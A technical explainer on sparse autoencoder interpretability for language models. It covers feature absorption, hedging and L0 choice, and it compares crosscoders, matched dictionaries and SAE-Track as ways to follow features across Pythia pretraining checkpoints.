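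Absorption can also be partial, with the general feature still active but weaker. In a synthetic test, the general concept varied in strength, so the fixed amount of it included in the specific feature was sometimes wrong. When both concepts were present at strength 1, the general feature activated at only 0.22, as a small correction. When the general concept's strength dropped to 0.75, its feature switched off. In another test, the specific concept appeared without the general one 5% of the time. When both were present, the general feature activated at 0.67, although the general concept's own strength had not changed.

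Absorption occurred in every dictionary the researchers tested, including hundreds from Gemma Scope, and more often in wider and sparser ones. Their count is probably too low, because it includes only cases where the main features are inactive and one other feature has a much larger effect than the rest. The count also stops at layer 17 of Gemma 2 2B, because by then attention has moved the spelling information to another token. In practice, a feature whose top examples all start with S may miss many words that start with S, and looking at more of its top examples won't show which ones.

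### Hedging

Making the dictionary smaller reduces absorption but causes a different problem. *Feature Hedging* (Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) shows that when a dictionary has too few features, those features pick up parts of correlated concepts that have no feature of their own.

The simplest case has two concepts and one feature. The general concept *p* is present on 25% of tokens, and the specific concept *c* is present on a fifth of those. So 20% of the activations are *p* alone, 5% are *p* + *c*, and the rest are zero. A feature pointing exactly along *p* reconstructs the first group perfectly but misses *c* in the second, giving an average squared error of 0.05.

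A direction tilted toward *c* gives a lower average error. If the encoder pattern and the direction are the same vector *d* of length 1, with no offsets or penalty, the average error is the average of ‖*x*‖² − (*d*·*x*)². This is lowest, at 0.038, when *d* has 0.24 parts of *c* for every part of *p*. This *d* reconstructs *p* alone slightly worse than the untilted direction does, and *p* + *c* considerably better. The result agrees with the trained autoencoder, whose feature was about a quarter as similar to the specific concept as to the general one.

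When two concepts occur together less often than chance, the feature for one includes a negative component of the other. A stronger L1 penalty doesn't prevent this, because the negative component never makes the feature active more often. The penalty doesn't help with the general and specific concepts either, since the specific one appears only where the general one's feature is already active. It can help when two concepts have a weak positive correlation.

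| | Absorption | Hedging |
|---|---|---|
| Main cause | Sparsity | Reconstruction error |
| Relation between the concepts | One implies the other, or nearly so | Any correlation |
| Which concepts have a feature | Both | Only one |
| Effect on encoder pattern and direction | Different | Much the same |
| In a wider dictionary | Worse | Better |

To measure hedging in Gemma 2 2B, Chanin and colleagues added 64 features to a trained dictionary and continued training. If an old feature had partly represented a concept that now has its own feature, the old feature's direction should change along the new one's. They compared this change with that in a copy of the old dictionary trained on the same extra tokens, and subtracted the overlap expected from random directions. Hedging was much worse in dictionaries with 4,096 features or fewer, but it was still present at 65,536, the largest size they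 tried. In one case, they added a single feature, and it learned to represent links to style sheets in web pages. The old feature whose component along the new direction shrank the most was one for "rel", an attribute used in such links.

### When too few features can be active

A dictionary can have a feature for every concept and still mix concepts together if its L0 is too low. In *Sparse but Wrong*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025) generated activations from 50 concepts with perpendicular directions, with an average of 11 concepts present at a time. Dictionaries with 50 features and an L0 of 11 learned the concepts exactly. At an L0 of 5, mixing affected every feature. At an L0 of 18, some features were also mixtures, but many were still correct.

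The cause is again reconstruction error. When two concepts are present but only one feature can be active, that feature recovers more of the activation if it includes part of the concept that usually appears with its own. At an L0 of 5, the trained dictionary had a squared error of 2.73, compared with 4.88 for the true dictionary at the same L0. In a smaller test with five concepts and a true L0 of 2, the researchers trained the correct dictionary at an L0 of 1.8, and its features began to mix. They also prove that below the true L0, the correct dictionary is not a local minimum of the error.

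This undermines the usual way of comparing training methods by their reconstruction at a given L0, because below the true L0, a method that found exactly the right concepts would score worse than one that mixed them.

Dictionaries that started training at an L0 of 20 and gradually moved down to 11 learned the right features, while those that started at 2 and moved up to 11 kept many wrong ones. It therefore seems safer to start with an L0 above the target and lower it during training.

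To detect mixing in language-model dictionaries, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso average the absolute cosine similarity of every pair of feature directions. This average is higher when many features contain parts of the same concepts, because their directions overlap more. In dictionaries of 32,768 features for Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B, it rose sharply when L0 fell below about 200. Classifiers that used only a few features also worked best near an L0 of 200. Many public dictionaries have an L0 under 100, which would be too low by this measure.

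However, 200 is not necessarily the correct L0. In the first-letter study of Gemma 2 2B, the letter features were cleanest at an L0 of 25–50 in the first half of the network and 50–100 in the second. At an L0 of 750, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso saw signs that sparsity was too low for some features and too high for others. They recommend their measure mainly for ruling out clearly wrong values, since for some layers it is nearly flat over a wide range.

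### Is there a single correct dictionary?

In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) ask whether a large enough dictionary would give a canonical list of features, meaning one that is unique, complete, and made of units that don't break down further.

To test whether a smaller dictionary is complete, researchers added features to it from a larger one, a procedure called stitching. If adding a feature lowers the reconstruction error, the smaller dictionary lacked some of that feature's information. If the error rises, the feature duplicates something already there, and the researchers instead use it to replace its counterparts in the smaller dictionary. Testing every combination would take too long, so they sorted features by their highest cosine similarity to any direction in the smaller dictionary. For GPT-2, adding features with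 a similarity below 0.7 mostly lowered the error, while adding those above 0.7 mostly raised it.

Adding the new features and then swapping the overlapping ones turned a GPT-2 dictionary of 768 features step by step into one of 12,288, with the error falling on average at each step. So a larger dictionary both refines old concepts and adds missing ones. The small dictionaries were incomplete, though this result can't show whether some much larger one would be complete.

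Some features in the larger dictionaries closely resembled several features in a smaller one, which suggests that the larger dictionaries' features are combinations. Suppose a network represents three colours and three shapes. Six features are enough, with two active for a blue square. A dictionary with room for nine can give each combination its own feature, so only one is active. If "blue" and "square" have perpendicular directions of length 1, this lowers the sum of strengths from 2 to 1.41, the same reduction as full absorption. Here neither concept implies the other, and colour and shape can be completely independent.

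Leask and colleagues looked for such combinations by training a second sparse autoencoder on the feature directions of the first. It broke down a feature for "Einstein" into parts they labeled "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person", among others. This is good evidence that features in a large dictionary needn't be elementary, but weaker evidence about how the network represents Einstein, because the parts also depend on the second autoencoder's own sparsity constraint and biases.

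Dorrell derives some of these preferences mathematically, for an ideal dictionary trained with an L1 penalty and free to choose the best strengths for every activation. One result concerns two features whose directions meet at an angle θ. Let *z* be the second feature's strength and *z̄* its average, and compute

*r* = (*z* − *z̄*) / *z̄*

on every token where the first feature is inactive. In an optimal dictionary, −cos θ must lie between the smallest and largest values of *r* on those tokens.

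If the first feature is "dog" and the second is "labrador", *r* is always −1, because "labrador" is inactive whenever "dog" is. The condition then requires cos θ = 1, so the two features have the same direction and are really one. An optimal dictionary therefore can't contain separate features for "dog" and "labrador" with their ordinary meanings. It can split "dog" into breeds, or keep a "dog" feature that is inactive on labradors, which is called absorption. Two independent concepts easily meet the condition if each is present on less than half of the tokens, because *r* then usually ranges from −1 to above 1.

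The theory also conflicts with the conjecture about true features. If two features are active on an activation, a single feature pointing straight at that activation reconstructs it just as well with a smaller penalty. The penalty therefore pushes wider dictionaries towards the uninformative extreme that Gao and colleagues described, with a direction for every activation, rather than towards a final list of concepts. The only exceptions are activations so close to the offset that using a feature would add more to the penalty than it would take off the reconstruction error. Real dictionaries are far from this extreme, but the same pressure applies to them.

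Dorrell checked the condition on a GPT-2 dictionary. Among 3,700 sufficiently active features, no pair violated it on the kind of English web text used for training. Violations appeared on French and German Wikipedia and on code. For example, a feature for French loan words, which is rarely active in English, was active on much of the French text, including everywhere that a feature for words like "as" was active. Whether one feature implies another can depend on the text as well as the network. Passing the test doesn't prove that a dictionary is optimal, because the conditions are necessary but not sufficient.

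### Nested dictionaries

The main remedy for absorption is the Matryoshka sparse autoencoder, which Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues proposed in 2025. It orders the features and makes the first few reconstruct the activation without help from the rest. If the nested dictionaries have sizes *m*₁ < *m*₂ < … < *m*ₙ, the loss is

*L* = ∑ᵢ (‖*x* − *x̂*ᵢ‖² + λ*S*ᵢ)

where *x̂*ᵢ is the reconstruction from the first *m*ᵢ features and *S*ᵢ is their sparsity penalty. BatchTopK versions leave out the penalty. Any term used to revive dead features is added separately.

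Suppose the smallest dictionary contains the "starts with S" feature but not the "short" feature. On "short", the activation is *p* + *c*. If the S feature is active, the small dictionary recovers *p* with a squared error of 1. If it is inactive, the error is 2, because the "short" feature isn't available to make up for it. Absorption now increases the loss, and general concepts tend to go into the early features, which are used in every term of the loss.

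The drawback is that the inner dictionaries are narrow, which leads to hedging. In *Feature Hedging*, Chanin and colleagues try to balance absorption and hedging by giving each inner dictionary's loss a smaller weight. Absorption subtracts some of the specific concept from the general feature's encoder pattern, and hedging adds some, so the two can partly cancel. In a synthetic test with one general concept and three specific ones, a weight of 0.25 on the inner loss gave an almost perfect dictionary.

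They tested this on Gemma 2 2B with nested dictionaries of 128, 512, 2,048, 8,192 and 32,768 features, and trained each setting with ten random seeds. A multiplier of 1 between levels gives an ordinary Matryoshka autoencoder, and 0 gives a standard one. A multiplier of 0.75 gives the five dictionaries weights of about 0.32, 0.42, 0.56, 0.75 and 1, respectively.

They used SAEBench, a collection of tests for sparse autoencoders by Karvonen, Rager and colleagues. A multiplier of about 0.75 beat both the standard version and the ordinary Matryoshka version on three measures: classification with a few features, feature splitting, and whether ablating the features for one concept leaves other concepts alone. It still did well on absorption. But higher multipliers did better in a test of removing a misleading cue from a classifier. The researchers had expected this test to agree with the ablation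 test, and they can't fully explain why it didn't.

Nesting improves some properties of the features and worsens others. A single weight per level can't balance absorption and hedging for every concept. These experiments cover only one layer of a fairly small model.

### Telling a split in the dictionary from a change in the network

This complicates the study of learning. If a dictionary for an early checkpoint has one base64 feature and a dictionary of the same size for a later checkpoint has three, the network may have learned to distinguish letters from digits in base64. But it may also have made the distinction all along, while the early dictionary's limited number of features represented other things.

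Training dictionaries of several sizes at both checkpoints can help tell these explanations apart. If a wider dictionary at the early checkpoint also has the three features, the later split probably reflects how the smaller dictionary allocated its features. If no size produces them early but most do later, a change in the network is more likely. A probe for the distinction provides a further check, but failing to find a feature shouldn't count as evidence that the information is absent.

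Absorption can make a concept look as if the network is forgetting it. If a "short" feature appears at a later checkpoint, the "starts with S" feature may go silent on that word even though the model spells it as well as before. To check for this, a researcher can take a probe direction *u* for the concept and add up what all the features contribute along it:

*f*₁(*d*₁·*u*) + *f*₂(*d*₂·*u*) + … + *f*ₘ(*d*ₘ·*u*)

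If the total stays the same while one feature's share falls, other features in the dictionary now represent more of the concept. The total can leave out whatever the dictionary fails to reconstruct, so it helps to compute *x*·*u* from the original activation as well.

Keeping L0 fixed across checkpoints doesn't remove the problem either. If a network comes to represent more concepts per token as it trains, an L0 that was high enough at first may become too low. Features would then mix concepts more at later checkpoints, and the network could seem to be learning muddled concepts when it is learning more of them. Repeating the analysis at a higher L0 would show whether the mixing goes away.

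## How can a feature be followed from one checkpoint to the next?

If a researcher trains one sparse autoencoder on a model's activations at step 1,000 and another at step 10,000, feature 812 in the first dictionary has no connection to feature 812 in the second, because the numbering depends on the random starting weights. Renumbering would solve this if both dictionaries contained the same features, but they usually don't, even when the network hasn't changed. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, compared autoencoders that differed only in their random seed. Dictionaries of 131,000 features, trained on an MLP block of Llama 3 8B, shared only 30% of their features. Someone who thought those dictionaries came from different checkpoints would wrongly conclude that most of the model's concepts had been replaced.

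A feature with no counterpart may be more than noise. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) found that features specific to one seed contribute little individually but reflect low-dimensional structure that recurs across seeds. For example, one dictionary might span a plane with the directions (1, 0) and (0, 1), and another with (0.71, 0.71) and (−0.71, 0.71). Both pairs span the same plane, but no direction in one has a cosine similarity above 0.71 with any direction in the other.

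### One dictionary for several checkpoints

A crosscoder avoids the matching problem by learning from all the checkpoints at once. *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing* (Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues, 2024) introduced crosscoders mainly to compare layers. A concept often stays in the residual stream for many layers, so separate autoencoders learn a copy of it at each one. A crosscoder can represent all the copies as one feature. Bayazit and colleagues applied the same equations to pairs and triplets of checkpoints. *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-training* (Ge, Shu and colleagues, 2025) applied a variant to 32 checkpoints of two Pythia models.

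To collect the data, researchers run the same text through every checkpoint and record the activations at the same layer. Let *x*(*t*) be the activation for one token at checkpoint *t*, with *T* checkpoints in all. The encoder is

*f* = ReLU(*E*(1)*x*(1) + *E*(2)*x*(2) + … + *E*(*T*)*x*(*T*) + *b*)

Each checkpoint has its own encoder matrix *E*(*t*). The crosscoder adds up their outputs before applying the ReLU, so each token gets a single list of feature strengths *f* that all the checkpoints share. The decoders are separate again:

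*x̂*(*t*) = *D*(*t*)*f* + *c*(*t*)

Column *i* of *D*(*t*) is *d*ᵢ(*t*), the direction of feature *i* at checkpoint *t*. Training minimises

*L* = ∑ₜ ‖*x*(*t*) − *x̂*(*t*)‖² + λ ∑ᵢ *f*ᵢ(‖*d*ᵢ(1)‖ + … + ‖*d*ᵢ(*T*)‖)

The first sum is the reconstruction error over all the checkpoints. The second multiplies each feature's strength by the total length of its directions.

The next table follows a feature for plural nouns through three checkpoints on one token, with offsets of zero.

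| Checkpoint | Activation | Encoder pattern | Contribution to the strength | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | (0.02, 0) | (0, 0) | 0 | (0.02, 0) |
| Middle | (0.6, 0) | (0.5, 0) | 0.3 | (0.6, 0) |
| Late | (0, 1) | (0, 0.7) | 0.7 | (0, 1) |

The contributions add up to a strength of 1, and multiplying each direction by 1 reproduces all three activations exactly. The penalty is λ × (0.02 + 0.6 + 1), or 1.62λ. The middle and late directions are perpendicular, but the crosscoder represents them as one feature. Lindsey and colleagues explain that a crosscoder identifies a feature by the data on which it is active, whereas an earlier method by Yun and colleagues identified it by a direction that stayed the same in every layer.

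Sharing the strengths also limits what a single feature can represent. Suppose the middle checkpoint represents "dogs" as plural but not "children", and the late checkpoint represents both as plural. A single plural feature active on both words would wrongly add a plural component to the reconstruction of the middle checkpoint's activation for "children". The crosscoder can avoid this error by learning separate features for regular and irregular plurals, with the irregular feature's direction near zero at the middle checkpoint. A researcher would then see a new feature even though the network had extended an existing concept to more words.

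Ge and colleagues consider two ways the alignment could fail. A crosscoder might put unrelated concepts from different checkpoints into one feature, but this would increase the reconstruction error, because each concept would also activate the feature at the checkpoints that don't represent it. It might also split one concept across several features, which would waste space in the dictionary. They saw this splitting only rarely, and among very active features.

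### How the penalty removes a feature from a checkpoint

If a feature doesn't help to reconstruct the activations at some checkpoint, giving it a direction there increases both the reconstruction error and the penalty, so the best length for that direction is zero. The penalty also removes directions that would reduce the error only slightly.

In a crosscoder, an L1 penalty causes shrinkage as it does in an ordinary autoencoder, but here it shrinks the length of a feature's direction at each checkpoint. Suppose the feature's strength on a token is fixed at 1, and the activation at one checkpoint has a component of size *a* along the feature's direction. The best length for the direction at that checkpoint is *a* − λ/2, or zero if *a* is smaller than λ/2. With λ = 0.2, a component of 1 gets a length of 0.9, while a component of 0.05 gets a length of zero. The penalty can therefore remove a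 feature from one checkpoint and leave it at another.

One could also join a feature's directions into one long vector and penalise its length, which gives λ*f*ᵢ√(‖*d*ᵢ(1)‖² + … + ‖*d*ᵢ(*T*)‖²). This penalty shrinks all the feature's directions by the same proportion and doesn't remove the weak ones. The table compares the two penalties at λ = 0.2, again with a strength of 1.

| Penalty | Length where the component is 1 | Length where the component is 0.05 |
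|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0.05 |
| Sum of the lengths | 0.9 | 0 |
| Length of the joined vector | 0.90 | 0.045 |

The joined version also favours shared features. If a concept is equally strong at two checkpoints, a single feature with two directions of length 1 has a joined length of 1.41, while two separate features have a total of 2. The sum of lengths is 2 for both arrangements, as in two separate autoencoders. Lindsey and colleagues therefore use the sum when they want to find features specific to one layer or model, or to compare the loss with that of separate autoencoders. They note that the joined version gives a better tradeoff between reconstruction error and the total number of active features.

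The sum makes it easier to sort features into shared and specific ones, but it can also make a weak feature look absent, which matters when researchers look for features that fine-tuning added.

Ge and colleagues replace the ReLU with a JumpReLU whose threshold also depends on the length of the direction. Feature *i* is active at checkpoint *t* only if

*z*ᵢ‖*d*ᵢ(*t*)‖ > θᵢ

where *z*ᵢ is the shared encoder value and θᵢ is a learned threshold. With a threshold of 0.1 and lengths of 0.02, 0.6 and 1.0, an encoder value of 1 activates the feature at the last two checkpoints. A value of 0.12 activates it only at the last one. The same feature can therefore be active at some checkpoints and inactive at others on the same token. Unneeded directions in this version keep a small positive length instead of reaching zero, so in one analysis Ge and colleagues count a feature as present only where its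 length exceeds 0.3.

### Reading the decoder norms

The length ‖*d*ᵢ(*t*)‖ is the decoder norm of feature *i* at checkpoint *t*, and researchers read it as how strongly the feature exists there. To compare two checkpoints, they compute the relative decoder norm:

*R*ᵢ = ‖*d*ᵢ(2)‖ / (‖*d*ᵢ(1)‖ + ‖*d*ᵢ(2)‖)

A value near 0 means the feature belongs almost entirely to the earlier checkpoint, and a value near 1 means it belongs almost entirely to the later one. At 0.5, the feature is equally strong in both.

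In the plural example, the decoder norms at the three checkpoints are 0.02, 0.6 and 1.0. The relative decoder norm is 0.6/(0.02 + 0.6), or about 0.97, for the first two checkpoints and 1.0/(0.6 + 1.0) = 0.625 for the last two. Almost all of the feature's strength at the middle checkpoint is new, and its decoder norm then grows by two thirds. A crosscoder trained only on the last two checkpoints would show that they share the feature, but not when it formed.

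The absolute size of a decoder norm means little by itself, as He, Shen and colleagues (2026) explain in *Learning to Read Out*. Doubling a feature's strengths and halving the length of all its decoder directions changes neither the reconstructions nor the penalty. Norms of 0.01, 0.3 and 0.5 therefore describe the same history as 0.02, 0.6 and 1.0. To compare histories, He, Shen and colleagues first divide each feature's norms by their maximum.

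The relative decoder norm also depends on the scale of the activations. If every activation doubles between two checkpoints, a feature that keeps the same share of the activation gets a relative decoder norm of 0.67 instead of 0.5. Rescaling each checkpoint's activations to a common size before training the crosscoder prevents this. Lindsey and colleagues rescaled each layer's activations in the same way, so that the layers would count about equally in the loss.

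Ge and colleagues compared decoder norms with the results of linear probes. For each feature in a 6,144-feature crosscoder, they trained a probe at every checkpoint to predict from that checkpoint's activation whether the feature was active. A low loss means the feature is easy to read at that checkpoint. The correlation between a feature's decoder norms and its probes' losses averaged −0.867, with a standard deviation of 0.153 across features. Decoder norms are therefore a good guide to how readable a feature is at a checkpoint, at least for this small Pythia model. But the crosscoder supplied the labels for the probes, so the test can't show that a feature matches a concept the model uses.

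### Matching separately trained dictionaries

Researchers can also train a separate autoencoder at each checkpoint and match the features afterwards. Stecher, Radovanović and colleagues (2026), in *Features have life history. And we should care*, did this at seven checkpoints of two Pythia models:

1. They trained a TopK autoencoder with 32 active features per token at each checkpoint, for each of four layers.
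2. They recorded every feature's strength on the same 20,000 tokens.
3. For each pair of neighbouring checkpoints, they computed the correlation between every feature in one dictionary and every feature in the other.
4. They chose the one-to-one matching with the highest total correlation, using a standard method called the Hungarian algorithm.
5. They accepted a match only if its correlation was at least 0.5. Matched features count as stable, unmatched features at the later checkpoint as born, and unmatched features at the earlier one as dead.
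6. They joined successive matches into lineages.

Maximising the total correlation can separate a feature from its best match. Suppose old feature A correlates at 0.9 with new feature P and 0.8 with Q, and old feature B correlates at 0.85 with P and 0.3 with Q. Pairing A with P leaves B with Q, for a total of 1.2. The algorithm instead pairs A with Q and B with P, for a total of 1.65.

Like a crosscoder, this method assumes that a concept activates on roughly the same tokens throughout training, but allows its direction to change. It also assumes that separately trained autoencoders divide the activations in similar ways. When they don't, the method records births and deaths that never happened in the network. Feature splitting has the same effect. If a rare feature that is either on or off splits into *n* equally common parts, each part's correlation with the original is about 1/√*n*. With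 two parts, the correlation is 0.71, so one part continues the lineage and the other counts as born. With four parts, it is just under 0.5, and the method records one death and four births.

These errors accumulate over a long lineage. If differences between training runs break 10% of true matches at each step, and the breaks are independent, only 53% of permanent features can be followed across all seven checkpoints. To estimate the error rate, a researcher could train two dictionaries with different seeds at the same checkpoint and match them. Any apparent birth or death would be false, because both dictionaries describe the same network.

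Stecher and colleagues also leave out rare concepts by ignoring features active on less than 0.5% of the sample, or 100 tokens. The Arabic-script feature that Bricken and colleagues studied would fall below this limit, because Arabic made up only 0.13% of their training tokens.

Training separate autoencoders for each checkpoint is still useful for comparing whole dictionaries, which doesn't require matching individual features. *How a Bilingual LM Becomes Bilingual* (2025) trained TopK autoencoders at six checkpoints of a 1.8-billion-parameter model, from step 10 to step 988,240. Each had 32,768 features, with 32 active per token, so researchers can compare, for example, how many features respond to both languages at each stage.

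### Starting each dictionary from the previous one

Xu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Tracking the Feature Dynamics in LLM Training*, reuse the autoencoder's weights so that they don't have to match features between checkpoints. Their method, SAE-Track, trains an autoencoder from random weights at the first checkpoint, then uses a copy of it as the starting point for the autoencoder at the second, and so on through the run. Feature 812 at one checkpoint is by definition the successor of feature 812 at the previous checkpoint.

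This assumes that activations change only a little between checkpoints. Xu and colleagues prove that a single step of gradient descent moves an activation by at most about η*LG*, where η is the learning rate, *G* is the largest possible gradient, and *L* limits how fast the activation changes with the weights. But most of Pythia's saved checkpoints are 1,000 steps apart, and the schedule for one of their runs uses only every fifth checkpoint late in training, which leaves gaps of 5,000 steps. The bound over 5,000 steps is 5,000 times as large, so it can't guarantee that a feature keeps its meaning.

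In practice, features sometimes changed meaning. Xu and colleagues describe one that was active on the word "firm" in both senses, "resolute" and "company", at the start of training. By the end, its top examples all used the word to mean a company. The feature's number stays the same through such a change, so researchers have to read the top examples at several checkpoints to notice it. It is also unclear how much of the change came from the network and how much from the autoencoder, which can move a feature to a different concept while adapting to the new activations.

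Because the dictionary has a fixed number of features, a concept that forms late has to take over an existing or inactive one. Features learned early could also occupy space that later concepts need. To test for this, Xu and colleagues started with the final autoencoder and worked backwards through the checkpoints. The overall pattern of feature formation stayed the same, which suggests that it doesn't depend on the order of training. The test is weaker evidence on whether any particular feature keeps its identity.

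Tracking also became unstable in a copy of GPT-2 small whose activations all pointed in nearly the same direction early in training. This was the only severe case among the models tested. Unlike a crosscoder, SAE-Track can run while the language model is still training, because it needs only the current checkpoint and the previous autoencoder.

### Applying one dictionary throughout

A researcher can also train one autoencoder, usually on the final checkpoint, and apply it unchanged to the others. Each feature then keeps the same number, encoder pattern and direction. Its strength on a given text can still differ between checkpoints, so this method can show that a feature has become active on new kinds of text.

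Applying a dictionary from the final checkpoint to earlier checkpoints relies on the network keeping each concept in the same direction. If the direction for plural nouns at an earlier checkpoint was 60 degrees away from its final direction, an encoder pattern along the final direction picks up only half of the concept's strength. At 90 degrees it picks up none, and the concept looks absent even though the earlier model represented it fully. The dictionary also has no features for concepts that the network stopped representing before the final checkpoint.

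How well a frozen dictionary works on another checkpoint depends on how much the network changed between the two. Lindsey and colleagues cite work by Kissane and colleagues in which autoencoders trained on a base model often transferred well to its fine-tuned version. Feature directions change much more during pretraining. Xu and colleagues found that they often kept rotating after a feature's meaning had settled, and Ge and colleagues found that most directions after about step 1,000 were nearly perpendicular to what they had been before. A frozen dictionary is therefore risky for early pretraining. Measuring its explained variance at every checkpoint helps, because if the dictionary reconstructs a checkpoint's activations badly, an inactive feature is weak evidence that the network lacks the concept.

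The table shows the expected result of each method for some simple changes in the network. The frozen dictionary comes from the final checkpoint.

| What happens in the network | Crosscoder | Separate dictionaries, matched | Each started from the last | Frozen dictionary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Equal norms | Some false births and deaths | Same feature | Same strengths |
| A concept's direction turns | Same feature, new direction | A match | Same feature, if the turn is gradual | The concept looks weak or absent earlier |
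| A concept extends to new tokens | An additional feature | A match, if the correlation stays high enough | Same feature, new meaning | Same feature, active on more tokens |
| A concept disappears | Norm falls towards zero | A death | The feature falls silent or changes meaning | No feature for it |

### What tracking costs

A crosscoder has an encoder and a decoder for every checkpoint, so its memory and compute grow in proportion to their number. One of Ge and colleagues' crosscoders has 98,304 features and covers 32 checkpoints of Pythia-160M, whose activations have 768 coordinates. The encoder and decoder matrices contain

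2 × 768 × 98,304 × 32 ≈ 4.8 billion

weights, about 30 times as many as the language model itself. Ge and colleagues spread the checkpoints over several processors, each of which encodes and decodes its own share, and add up the encoder outputs across processors.

The activations also take up space. Ge and colleagues trained on 800 million tokens, and each of the 32 checkpoints produces an activation for every token. Storing them all at two bytes per number would take about 39 terabytes. Reusing a smaller set might take much less. Koriagin and colleagues found 1,250 distinct activations per feature sufficient for ordinary autoencoders. If that also holds here, activations from about 123 million tokens would be enough, which would take up about 6 terabytes.

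A crosscoder can take more compute than separate autoencoders, depending on how the two are matched. Lindsey and colleagues calculate that training a crosscoder with *F* features on *L* layers takes the same compute as training *L* autoencoders with *F* features each, and the same calculation applies to checkpoints in place of layers. In their experiment on an 18-layer model, the crosscoder had a lower loss than separate autoencoders with the same total number of features. But at large budgets it needed about twice the compute to reach the same loss, because finding the shared structure takes extra training. They also tried to save compute by limiting each feature to a few neighbouring layers, but this worked no better than a smaller crosscoder covering all the layers.

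Sharing features across checkpoints doesn't seem to reduce a crosscoder's quality much. Ge and colleagues got explained variance and L0 comparable to those of autoencoders trained separately on each checkpoint, and a slightly better trade-off between the two at the final checkpoint. In Bayazit and colleagues' smaller crosscoders, which had 16,384 features, the added loss was mostly below 0.2, even at early checkpoints. Training on only two or three checkpoints takes less compute, but the researcher has to choose them well. Bayazit and colleagues chose checkpoints where the model's grammar scores or activations were changing quickly.

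Starting each autoencoder from the previous one takes much less compute than training each one from scratch. In one of Xu and colleagues' examples, the first autoencoder used 300 million tokens, the next four used 5 million each, and the rest used 15 million each. Over 57 checkpoints, that comes to about 1.1 billion tokens, compared with 17 billion if every autoencoder had needed 300 million. A frozen dictionary takes even less compute because it is trained only once, although the researcher must still compute activations at every checkpoint.

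Crosscoders can also be trained without activations on one part of the network, the unembedding matrix, which converts the last layer's output into a score for each token in the vocabulary. Each row of this matrix is a vector that changes during training, so the rows can take the place of activations. He et al. trained crosscoders on the rows from 32 checkpoints per model, and these explained between 81% and 92% of the variance in the rows of three Pythia models and OLMo-2-7B. This method needs only the saved weights and covers the whole vocabulary, but it can't show concepts that form in the middle layers.

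### What single features leave out

Each of these methods gives a separate history for every feature, but a network also combines features. When it combines them through a nonlinear function, the result can't be divided neatly among them. For example, a neuron might subtract 1 from its input and then apply a ReLU. If features A and B each add 0.8 to the input, either one alone gives an output of zero, but together they give 0.6. Ablating either one removes the whole 0.6, so the two ablation effects add up to 1.2, twice the actual output.

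*Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) measures how common such combinations are, using crosscoders trained across the layers of small language models. For each neuron and token, it finds the dominant feature, which contributes most to the neuron's input. Every other feature's interaction score is the size of its contribution to that input, scaled by how strongly the neuron affects the block's output. If the dominant feature accounted for nearly all of the input, a researcher could explain each neuron's activity on a token with a single feature.

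In a standard crosscoder for a model with 33 million parameters, the dominant feature supplied on average only 30% of the total contribution. When the experimenters kept only that feature at each neuron in the middle layer, the reconstruction preserved 10% of the performance it had with all features. Training crosscoders with an extra penalty on the other features' contributions raised the dominant feature's share to about 60%, with almost no increase in reconstruction error. At one setting of the penalty, keeping only the dominant feature preserved 63% of the performance. The amount of interaction therefore depends partly on how the crosscoder divides the activations. However, a stronger penalty made the full reconstruction considerably worse.

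These experiments compared layers, not checkpoints, but interactions between features also affect how to interpret a feature's history. If feature A exists throughout training and B forms halfway through, the neuron in the example is inactive until B appears. From then on, A affects the model's output through that neuron, even if A's decoder norm and direction haven't changed.

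## When do features form during pretraining?

A Pythia model trains for 143,000 steps, and most of the features that researchers have tracked during training form in the first few thousand. Three studies give the details, each using its own tracking method and checkpoints.

| | Ge and colleagues | Xu and colleagues | Stecher and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tracking method | One crosscoder for all checkpoints | Each dictionary started from the last | Separate dictionaries, matched afterwards |
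| Pythia models | 160M, 6.9B | 160M, 410M, 1.4B | 160M, 410M |
| Other models | None | Two versions of GPT-2 | None |
| Checkpoints | 32 | 57 in the main example | 7 |
| Checkpoints before step 1,000 | About 10 | 11 | 1 (step 0) |

Ge and colleagues (ICLR 2026) trained their crosscoders on the middle layer of each model. For the 160-million-parameter model, the dictionaries ranged from 6,144 to 98,304 features, or 8 to 128 times the number of dimensions in the activation. The largest dictionary had a considerably better tradeoff between sparsity and reconstruction than the smallest, explaining more variance with fewer active features. The 6.9-billion-parameter model has only one crosscoder, with 32,768 features (8 times the model's width), so the results for that model are coarser.

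### What a dictionary finds before training starts

An untrained network already has features. Ge and colleagues plotted the decoder norms of 50 randomly chosen features throughout training and found that some were present at step 0. These initialisation features weaken suddenly around step 128, recover, and then slowly fade. They make up the majority of features in the first two layers of the smaller model. Stecher and colleagues counted 3,327 active features across four layers of the same model at step 0, compared with 2,408 at the end of training.

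Most of these early features seem to be what Xu and colleagues call token-level features, which are active mainly on one token, such as "century". Every occurrence of a token enters the network as the same vector, and a few layers of random weights change all the occurrences in similar ways. The activations for "century" therefore lie close together even before training, so an autoencoder can pick them out.

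### The wave around step 1,000

Emergent features, the other main group in the crosscoders, begin to form around step 1,000, when the model has processed about 2 billion tokens (0.7% of the total). They peak at various later times.

Most emergent features then persist. In the largest crosscoder, Ge and colleagues found that most had a decoder norm above 0.3 at more than 60% of the checkpoints. Only 12 of the 32 checkpoints come after step 10,000, so a feature that formed later than that could reach at most 38%. To pass 60%, a feature has to form by about step 3,000 and last for nearly the whole run.

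Stecher and colleagues report that features form about 40 times faster in the first 1% of training than afterwards. This figure compares rates per step calculated from their published counts, which weight each new feature by the number of sampled tokens on which it is active, so broad features count for more than narrow ones.

| Steps | Births, 160M (thousands) | Per step | Births, 410M (thousands) | Per step |
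|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–1,000 | 1,288 | 1,288 | 1,414 | 1,414 |
| 1,000–10,000 | 154 | 17 | 287 | 32 |
| 10,000–143,000 | 91 | 0.7 | 82 | 0.6 |

The rate falls by a factor of 75 in the smaller model and 44 in the larger one between the first 1,000 steps and the next 9,000. The figure of 40 therefore fits a comparison between these two periods. The rate in the first 1,000 steps is several hundred times higher than the rate over the whole rest of the run.

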